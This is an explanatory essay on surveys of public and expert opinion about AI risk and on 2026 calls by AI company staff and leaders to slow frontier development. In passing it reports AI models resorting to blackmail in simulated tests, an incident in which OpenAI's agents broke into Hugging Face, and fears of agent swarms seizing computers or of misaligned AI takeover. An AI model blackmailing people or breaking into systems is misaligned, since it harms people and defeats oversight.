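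Opinion about AI can change within a few months. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 people in February–March and again in June–July, so a different mix of respondents can't explain the changes it found. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1), while the share expecting AI to harm the country did not clearly change (−1.4 points, interval −5.1 to 2.3). The second round ended on 19 July, so respondents had seen at most the start of the summer's news. Asking the same people about human control of AI before and after an incident would better show whether incidents change public concern.

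### What a text or a talk can change

Trends in public concern can't separate one cause from everything else that happened in the same year, but an experiment can if the researchers randomly assign what people read. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the common complaint that human-like descriptions of AI distort public opinion. They recruited Americans with no computer science background through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed 815 responses after excluding people who failed a reading test.

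Each participant answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, and then answered more questions. For the main comparison, the researchers wrote two versions of the same articles. For example, where one version had how models "think and make the decisions they do", the other had "the mechanisms behind them". Half of these sets of articles were about language models and half were about recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. The outcomes included fear of losing control over AI, confidence in safety testing, and AI's overall effect on society.

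To judge the results, Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

$$BF_{10} = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid \text{the reading had an effect})}{p(\text{data} \mid \text{it had no effect})}.$$

A value well above 1 favours an effect and a value well below 1 favours no effect. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this measure can provide evidence that a treatment had little or no effect. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like language on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including loss of control and safety testing, and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive. Human-like language may still have an effect that is too small for this sample to detect, or one that builds up over years of headlines.

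A fifth group of 97 people read explicit warnings about AI, including an overview of catastrophic risks and a report on AI models that resorted to blackmail in simulated tests. This is the closest the research comes to testing how people respond to news about rogue AI. These readers became less positive about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000) and less confident in safety testing (about 37). Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change. Surprisingly, the evidence was inconclusive on whether their views about loss of control changed.

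The result on safety testing is weaker than it looks, because the researchers asked this group different questions about testing before and after reading, always in the same order. If people tend to answer the later questions with more doubt, confidence would have fallen even without the articles. The question on AI's effect on society was the same both times, so that shift is harder to attribute to the questions. The main comparison also avoids the problem, because both groups got the same questions.

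*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of a live audience at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised questions and counterarguments for 35 minutes before the audience could do the same. Before and after the event, audience members chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming companies developed it largely unimpeded.

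Among the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 kept them the same. Estimates rose most among newcomers: by an average of 12 points for those who had heard a little about the topic, 10 for those who had heard a moderate amount and 3 for those who had heard a great deal. The average among the ten self-described experts fell by 4 points, but only two of them changed their answers.

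The 50.5% is useless as an estimate of public opinion, because these people chose to spend an evening at a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This self-selection doesn't by itself explain the rise, since the same people answered both times, but it limits who the rise applies to. People who choose such a talk may be unusually open to its argument, which would make the effect larger among them than in the general public. But the public contains far more newcomers, and newcomers moved most. It isn't clear which of these matters more.

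Dropout adds another bias. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 40 completed the first survey but not the second. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average rise falls from about 6 points to a little over 4. The study also had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the two researchers. A rise of a few points on the night is believable, but nobody checked whether it lasted.

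### Personal use, age, party and trust

People who use AI a lot are more optimistic about it in general. In Annenberg's June–July survey, 54% of non-users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. Using AI may reassure people, but people who already like AI are also more likely to use it.

Concern about extinction, by contrast, has been higher among people who use AI more. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never used them. Perhaps people who think AI is powerful are quicker both to adopt it and to fear it. Ordinary worry was about as common among daily users in the Rutgers survey (48%) as among all respondents (50%).

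Fear for jobs may partly explain the rise in concern among young adults, but it can't be the whole explanation. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while their general concern rose from 39% to 55%. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share expecting job losses also rose slightly, from 69% to 72%, but general concern fell from 56% to 47%. Job fears may matter more to people at the start of a career.

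Concern about AI has grown among Democrats and liberals relative to Republicans and conservatives. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a repost of Pew's analysis, reports that Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021. By Pew's June 2025 survey, the two were about level at 50% and 51%. In YouGov's figures, concern about extinction from AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals and stayed at about 45% among conservatives. Rutgers found that confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats between late 2024 and summer 2026 and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, while the overall figure barely moved.

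People taking their cue from party leaders could explain a swap like that, since the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two Rutgers surveys, but none of these polls tested that explanation. Personal use of AI also varies with politics. In YouGov (2026), 28% of very conservative Americans said they regularly use AI, compared with 18% of the very liberal. Some of the apparent effect of using AI could therefore be an effect of politics, or the reverse.

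Background characteristics explain little of the variation in people's concern about AI. In a regression by Clearer Thinking, which publishes research on decision-making, they accounted for only 8% of it, and political alignment had no significant effect. The regression's concern score combined many different concerns, which could hide political differences on any one of them.

Distrust of the people in charge of AI is widespread enough that it could be a cause of public concern. In September, 74% of adults told Quinnipiac University they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. In April 2025, only 5% had said the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests, though 54% didn't know enough to say.

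Among under-30s in Gallup's survey, concern also rose as trust fell. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%, while the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose by 11 points. The link is weaker among adults as a whole. Their trust was still higher in 2026 than in 2023, but about the same share saw more harm than good in both years. Concern could also cause distrust, which may be why the warnings in Hou and colleagues' experiment lowered readers' confidence in safety testing.

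## What AI researchers and forecasters expect

Half of the AI researchers who answered a large survey in 2023 gave at least a 5% chance to AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. A year later, a different team asked researchers what worried them most about AI, and only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, meaning extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. These results are compatible because a person can think a disaster is possible and still worry more about something more likely. Experts are more hopeful about AI than the public is, but they also give a higher probability to AI causing a major disaster by 2050.

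### Who took part

Katja Grace has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016 for AI Impacts, a research organisation. In 2023 her team wrote to everyone they could find contact details for who had published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, about 20,000 people. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team tried to avoid attracting mainly worried people by giving the topic in the invitation as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk, and by paying people $50 to take part. They got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

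Grace ran the survey again in 2024. In July 2025 she wrote in the forum discussion *AI researcher surveys with similar results to Katja Grace* that the results "should be out soon". They still appear to be unpublished, so the newest figures from this series are three years old.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey from University College London (UCL). The team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI articles in an online repository and did not pay participants. The reported response rate of 7.6% matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. Of these, 5,318 finished, and the analysis includes 4,260, about 4% of those invited. Grace compares that 4% with her own survey's 15%, which is a little unfair because the 15% counts everyone who entered any answer. About 14% of the people invited to her survey reached the end,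 compared with about 5% for UCL's.

The Forecasting Research Institute instead recruited a standing panel, which answers new questions in repeated rounds, or waves. *Introducing LEAP* (Longitudinal Expert AI Panel) lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also has 1,400 members of the public and 60 "superforecasters", people with a record of very accurate predictions. Some of them earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of an earlier forecasting tournament, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In a 2025 round, 277 experts answered, according to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025). That is about four in five of the panel's experts, but it leaves out anyone who declined to join the panel, so it isn't comparable with AI Impacts' 15%.

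The smallest and most worried group is people who were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only event for leaders in AI safety and related fields. The organisers surveyed them in February 2026, and the published results cover the 59 who agreed to share their answers.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors (15% of those contacted) | Chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
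| UCL, 2024 | 4,260 authors (about 4%) | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | Malicious use 10.6%, existential risk 3.4% |
| Forecasting panel, May–June 2026 | Recruited experts | Chance that AI causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Median of 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 59 invited people | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median of 25% |

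### The middle answer and the average answer

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order, and the mean is their sum divided by how many there are. Suppose five researchers put the chance of extinction at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 64%. The median is 5%, but the mean is

$$\frac{0+1+5+10+64}{5} = 16\%.$$

In the example, one alarmed researcher contributes 64 of the total 80 points. If that researcher had said 24% instead, the mean would have halved to 8% and the median would have stayed at 5%. The real answers look much like the example. Kestin and Soares give a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the most general version of AI Impacts' question, which 1,321 people answered.

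The median better describes a typical researcher. The mean is useful if you don't know which researcher to believe, because it is the probability you would reach by giving each of them equal weight. But it is more sensitive to careless answers. Someone who types 50% to express "no idea" adds ten times as much to the mean as someone who has thought hard and settled on 5%.

Researchers disagree more than both numbers suggest. Between 38% and 51% of AI Impacts' respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. So the estimate in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) is high but not an outlier. The summit attendees gave higher estimates, with a mean of 34%, but were just as divided, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

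### Why so few researchers name extinction

As in the polls of the public, researchers can rank a danger low without dismissing it. Imagined answers from 100 researchers show how. All of them put the chance of extinction at 5%, but 97 worry most about an existing problem such as fraud, and the other three worry most about extinction. A survey of probabilities would find a median of 5%, while a survey of main worries would find that 3% named extinction.

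The UCL team sorted 3,718 answers to their open question into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer, and found that no single worry dominated.

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues use "malicious use" for deliberate harm and "misuse" for incorrect or inappropriate use, but their sample answer for "misuse" is about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds deliberate. Karanam, the team's main coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents described specific cases, so their meaning was often ambiguous. Deliberate harm therefore accounts for at least 10.6% of the answers, and perhaps much more.

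The three categories closest to rogue AI (alignment and control, existential risk, and disempowerment) together account for at most 8.4%, because one answer could fall into more than one category. So researchers mention deliberate harm more often than loss of control, which is the same order as in Quinnipiac's poll of the public.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. Their open question can't establish that because respondents could give only one main worry, so a researcher who dismisses extinction looks the same as one who ranks it second. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most mental tasks, is inevitable. About 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with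 1% of those who didn't agree.

AI Impacts' 5% estimate of extinction risk does not measure how worried researchers are about AI overall. Katja Grace, who led the survey, says AI researchers commonly seem more concerned about problems other than extinction. More than half of respondents thought AI-driven misinformation deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

### What the forecasting panel expects

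*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), which covers a wave from 19 May to 10 June, reports panelists' forecasts of harm on a much smaller scale than extinction. The median estimate of the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

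If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance of it coming by 2035 and a 25% chance of it coming by 2031. Multiplying the experts' median estimates of whether and when it will happen gives a rough overall chance of 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

Fifty deaths is a much lower threshold than extinction, and a single airliner crash could reach it. The causes forecasters most often expected were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems, then transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The 62% therefore covers ordinary errors, misuse and possibly rogue AI combined, and is not the chance of any one of them.

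For a global catastrophe, the Forecasting Research Institute set the bar at more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years. It also had forecasters imagine two futures. In the slow one, AI is no more than a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans across mental and physical tasks. The experts' median forecasts were:

| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
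|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Rapid progress makes a catastrophe by 2050 or 2100 five times as likely in these forecasts. To turn the two columns into a single probability, you also need to decide how likely each future is. Ignoring anything in between, a person who gives rapid progress a 30% chance would put the risk by 2100 at

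$$0.3 \times 10\% + 0.7 \times 2\% = 4.4\%.$$

If the probability of rapid progress is 80%, the same calculation gives 8.4%. Much of the disagreement about catastrophe could therefore be disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress adds risk because it leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

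The experts also estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause. With rapid progress, their median estimate for 2100 was 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%.

Of the forecasts here, those for cybercrime come closest to covering AI misuse, though they include crimes committed without AI. Reported losses doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected them to roughly double again by 2031 even if AI progress was slow. Many forecasters pointed to deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages. The median expert also gave about a 25% chance that, with rapid AI progress, two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040.

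Forecasters expect governments to respond, but not quickly. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey wave closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This didn't count as restricting a first release, because Anthropic had already released both models.

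*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct comparison of misuse and rogue AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings, see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons, and then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries. Some nominated themselves, and others came by direct invitation or through colleagues. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 20% completed the survey.

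These experts put a 21% chance on AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions, and about 17% on misaligned AI doing so. With "pragmatic" precautions, the figures fell to 12% and 9%. The 95% confidence interval for the 21% estimate is 15% to 28%, so the lead for misuse is small compared with the uncertainty. The estimates are high partly because "catastrophic" harm included $100 billion in losses or an equally serious blow to rights or democracy, as well as a million deaths. The experts also rated only the risks they specialised in, which Saeri and colleagues admit may have raised the estimates.

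### Where experts and the public differ

The public is more doubtful than researchers that AI is worth having. In the UCL survey, 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. 36% of the public thought AI couldn't improve people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. The public also cared more about whether AI systems can explain their decisions. The researchers came from 92 countries, but O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial difference between those in the UK and the rest.

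The order reverses for the chance of a major AI-driven disaster by 2050, which experts put at 62% and the public at 35%. One likely reason is that the public expects AI to be less capable. In the forecasting panel's early waves, the public predicted less AI progress than experts in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. People who expect AI to remain a mediocre assistant have less reason to fear that it will bring down a power grid or to expect much benefit from it.

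Experts are also more likely than the public to see both high risks and high benefits in AI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists that classed 41% of them this way, compared with 21% of the public. Experts' answers to a general question about whether AI is good or bad are therefore a poor guide to what they think about catastrophe.

AI researchers and the public differ little when they choose from a list of possible harms. The top three for both the researchers UCL surveyed and the British public were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

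The public and AI experts also want similar things from governments. In 2025 Pew Research Center compared the public with 1,013 AI experts. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the experts were more optimistic about AI, but both groups wanted more regulation. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 77% of the public wanted companies to slow or stop it.

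### Do worried researchers answer more often?

A response rate of 15% means that 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not answer. This matters only if they think differently from those who did, which is called non-response bias. If $r$ is the response rate, $p_R$ the share of respondents who hold a view and $p_N$ the share of non-respondents who hold it, the error is

$$\text{bias} = (1-r)(p_R - p_N).$$

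Suppose 55% of respondents put the chance of extinction at 5% or more, but only 40% of non-respondents would. With a 15% response rate, the true share is 42%, so the survey overstates it by about 13 percentage points, and the median for the whole field is below 5%. With a 4% response rate, the error is about 14 points. The dispute over whose response rate is higher therefore matters little, because both rates are so low that the size of the error depends almost entirely on why people didn't answer.

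Grace has good evidence that self-selection did not skew the answers much. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions on extinction. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The most useful evidence is that respondents who had thought about the topic "a little" or "very little" gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. These people are unlikely to have taken part in order to warn about AI.

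Sceptics may still have declined to take the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the questions and declined because many took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Grace replies that only about 15% of people who look at the questions leave without answering, and that most of them probably leave before any mention of extinction. Other differences in who took part partly offset each other. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia also took part less often, and they gave higher estimates of extinction risk.

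Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspects that junior researchers are more likely to reply. She also objected that the team had left out the main AI ethics conferences. Payments and reminders don't solve that, because researchers who publish only at those conferences were never invited.

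The UCL researchers accept that their survey probably has some self-selection too, and they didn't pay participants to reduce it. The summit's organizers selected their guests deliberately. People who think AI is likely to end badly are more likely to make a career of preventing it, so the 25% median can't be generalized to all AI researchers. This selection isn't evidence that these people are wrong, since it would also apply to epidemiologists who worry about pandemics.

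The summit survey is more informative about priorities within that group. 73% of respondents said the field should direct more effort to the risk of people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. Respondents leaned slightly towards less effort than now on the risk of takeover by misaligned AI. These answers probably reflect what they considered neglected rather than what they feared most, and some of the event's reading material had argued for the same priority.

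### How the wording moves the answer

AI Impacts asked three randomly chosen groups slightly different questions about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. One group estimated the chance that "future AI advances" would cause it, and another estimated the chance that they would do so within 100 years. The median answer in both groups was 5%. The third group estimated the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause it, and their median answer was 10%.

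The 10% estimate for extinction caused by AI that people can't control should not be higher than the 5% estimate for extinction caused by AI advances in general, because the second event includes the first. Spelling out a cause probably made extinction easier to imagine. A few extra words doubled the estimate, which is a good reason not to read much into the difference between 5% and 10%.

Like the poll questions on human survival, the broader question covers misuse as well as rogue AI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked AI models the same question word for word and listed possible causes, including malicious use and an AI race. The models' 10% estimate is hardly independent of human opinion, since they learned from human writing, which includes plenty about AI risk.

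Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the 2023 survey. He complained to Scientific American that the questions gave no mechanism for extinction and were unclear about what the imagined AI could do. Grace's team tested the questions by having people think aloud as they answered, and half of the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation before extinction came up. This weakens the charge that the survey primed people to think about doom, but it doesn't address van Erven's complaints, and Grace concedes that it's unclear which very bad outcomes people had in mind. Some may have put most of their 5% on humanity losing power rather than dying out.

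An earlier study of long-range forecasting found a much larger effect. Researchers gave one group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had them answer in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace doubts that this undermines her result. She argues that someone who really means 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers. She adds that, as far as she knows, nobody has seen the effect more than once.

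Her point about rounding is convincing, but a person with no firm estimate may also err by choosing whatever number seems small on the scale in front of them. That might be 5% in a box for percentages and 1 in a million after reading about lightning. The experiment doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth.

The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that experts gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. It corrected its wording after readers pointed out that panelists had predicted what share of the panel would later pick "rapid" as the closest description of reality. An expert who was sure that progress would be slow, but expected 23% of the panel to pick "rapid", should also have answered 23%.

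### Can anyone check these probabilities?

Dietterich's deeper objection is that most people who answer such surveys aren't analyzing the risk carefully. No one has a record of predicting human extinction correctly, and there are no comparable cases from which to calculate how often AI causes it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, selection and anchoring among the limits of expert surveys, and suggests that questioning the same panel repeatedly may help show who updates their forecasts sensibly.

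A panel also makes forecasts that can later be checked. In 2025, the median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of very hard math problems.

Forecasters often grade such predictions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast $p$ and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The median expert's 60% scores $(1-0.6)^2 = 0.16$ if AI provides that help by 2040 and $0.6^2 = 0.36$ if it doesn't. If it does, the most optimistic quarter of experts, who gave at least 81%, score 0.04 or lower, and the most doubtful quarter, who gave 30% or less, score 0.49 or higher. If it doesn't, the doubtful quarter score best, at 0.09 or lower.

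One result can't show who forecasts well, and skill at predicting mathematics may not carry over to predicting disasters. The forecasts about cybercrime and 50-death events should provide a better test within a decade, but the extinction forecasts can never be usefully tested.

Grace accepts that the numbers are rough but defends collecting them. People used to say that nobody who worked in AI took extinction seriously, and her survey shows otherwise. She also argues that governments can't avoid guessing how dangerous AI is, because any decision to speed it up or slow it down depends on such a guess. Both points are right, but they justify using the survey as a reason to investigate the danger, not as a measurement of it.

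How far one can discount the numbers depends on the decision. Suppose the 5% is a hundred times too high, and the real chance of extinction is 1 in 2,000. With about 8 billion people alive, that still means 4 million expected deaths, enough to justify a large effort to find out more. If the 5% is a million times too high, as the lightning experiment might suggest, expected deaths drop to 400, and fraud and cybercrime would deserve attention first. The surveys can't rule out the second case, though it would require thousands of researchers to be wildly wrong about their own field. The surveys are even less useful for choosing between safeguards, because a probability of disaster doesn't show which precautions would reduce it.

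## What scientists and AI company staff have warned, and how critics answer

Since 2023, many AI scientists and company employees have signed public statements calling for specific action on AI. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI down. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI went further and said the industry needed to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and President Trump both opposed the idea.

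### From a pause to the option of one

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It also called for shared safety rules, checked by outside experts, that would make such systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", according to ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*. No leading company paused. Many of the signatories later interviewed had neither expected nor called for a pause, but they all thought AI was moving dangerously fast.

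In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. It did not commit the signatories to anything, so it was easy to sign. An October 2025 statement against building superintelligence drew over 50,000 signatures, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

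The employees' statement of 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, says that leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. It says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

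The signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signatories he had talked to didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Dean Ball, who signed as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for it.

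On the first day, 1,134 people signed, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported. Of these, 267 kept their names off the public list, according to a copy in *Pacing the Frontier* by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). The total later passed 1,300. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, along with Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic.

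A count in Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, compares the signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The other 96% of staff at these companies may have disagreed with the statement, never seen it, or preferred not to sign anything, so the count can't show what a typical employee thinks. It does show that some of the people who run the research share the concern.

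Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI could sign the statement fairly safely, and they were not revolting against their employers by doing so. Both companies endorsed it, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the signatories' wording was much too soft. They began by saying that AI could create a better future but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares replied that officials would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed over whether its chance of collapse was 2–20% or 90%. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that the wording is vague but thinks this was deliberate and wise, because it let people sign without agreeing on how great the danger is. The signatures are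 therefore good evidence of support for preparing a slowdown, but weak evidence that a thousand insiders expect a catastrophe.

### The September proposals

Six weeks later Amodei decided that preparation was no longer enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

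Amodei saw little sense in the pause proposed in 2023. He thought models were then too weak to act coherently as agents, and compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

Under his plan, each frontier company would first let in a team of outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, especially China.

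The evaluators were the only measure a company could arrange on its own, and Anthropic committed to them at once. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) explained that they would have "employee-like access", which means offices, badges and company laptops. Evaluators who only receive a finished model can't tell how the company trained it or what else it is training. Evaluators working inside the company could also examine the training process, check whether staff follow the company's safety rules, and report incidents.

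OpenAI was moving in the same direction. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying he believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for national rules on independent assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity, along with shared measures of how close companies were to recursive self-improvement. After the essay, Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to let evaluators in too.

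Altman stressed that pacing did not mean stopping. Progress would still be rapid, he said, but slower than it could be, because safety cases and monitoring have significant costs. By his account, the slowdown is a side effect of careful work, so a company that made its safety checks more efficient could speed up again. Amodei's second step goes further because it includes limits on the rate of progress.

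Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, calls for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. By then Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators. Amodei still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

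### Zuckerberg's objection and Trump's

Zuckerberg argues in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, because it faces "significant liability" if they cause harm. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe, without asking its rivals to wait. He also wants companies to use most of their computing power to serve people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement.

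Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has gone further and said AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the July statement. His signature is consistent with Zuckerberg's position only if the tools for a joint slowdown turn out not to be needed.

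Trump's main objection to an AI slowdown is competition with China. On 13 September he told reporters that the US was ahead, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He accepted that guardrails were possible but said "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen".

These are separate claims, and the one about China would matter even if the dangers were real. Suppose US companies are nine months ahead of Chinese ones. If US companies give up a year of progress to work on safety and Chinese companies don't, the US companies lose their lead. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two", so his plan requires either a longer lead or China's participation. To lengthen the lead, Anthropic proposes blocking sales of the most advanced chips to China. As for China's participation, Amodei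 has praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is far short of an agreement on the speed of AI development, but it's more cooperation than Trump's remarks suggested.

### Why companies that want to slow down keep going

The July signatories said that competition stops any company from slowing down alone. A table with made-up scores shows how this can happen even if every company would prefer a general slowdown. Each cell gives company A's score first and company B's second, and higher scores are better.

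| | B slows | B keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A keeps going** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing too and 4 by continuing, because it wins B's customers. If B continues, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by continuing. So A does better by continuing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing. Axios points out that this is the prisoner's dilemma.

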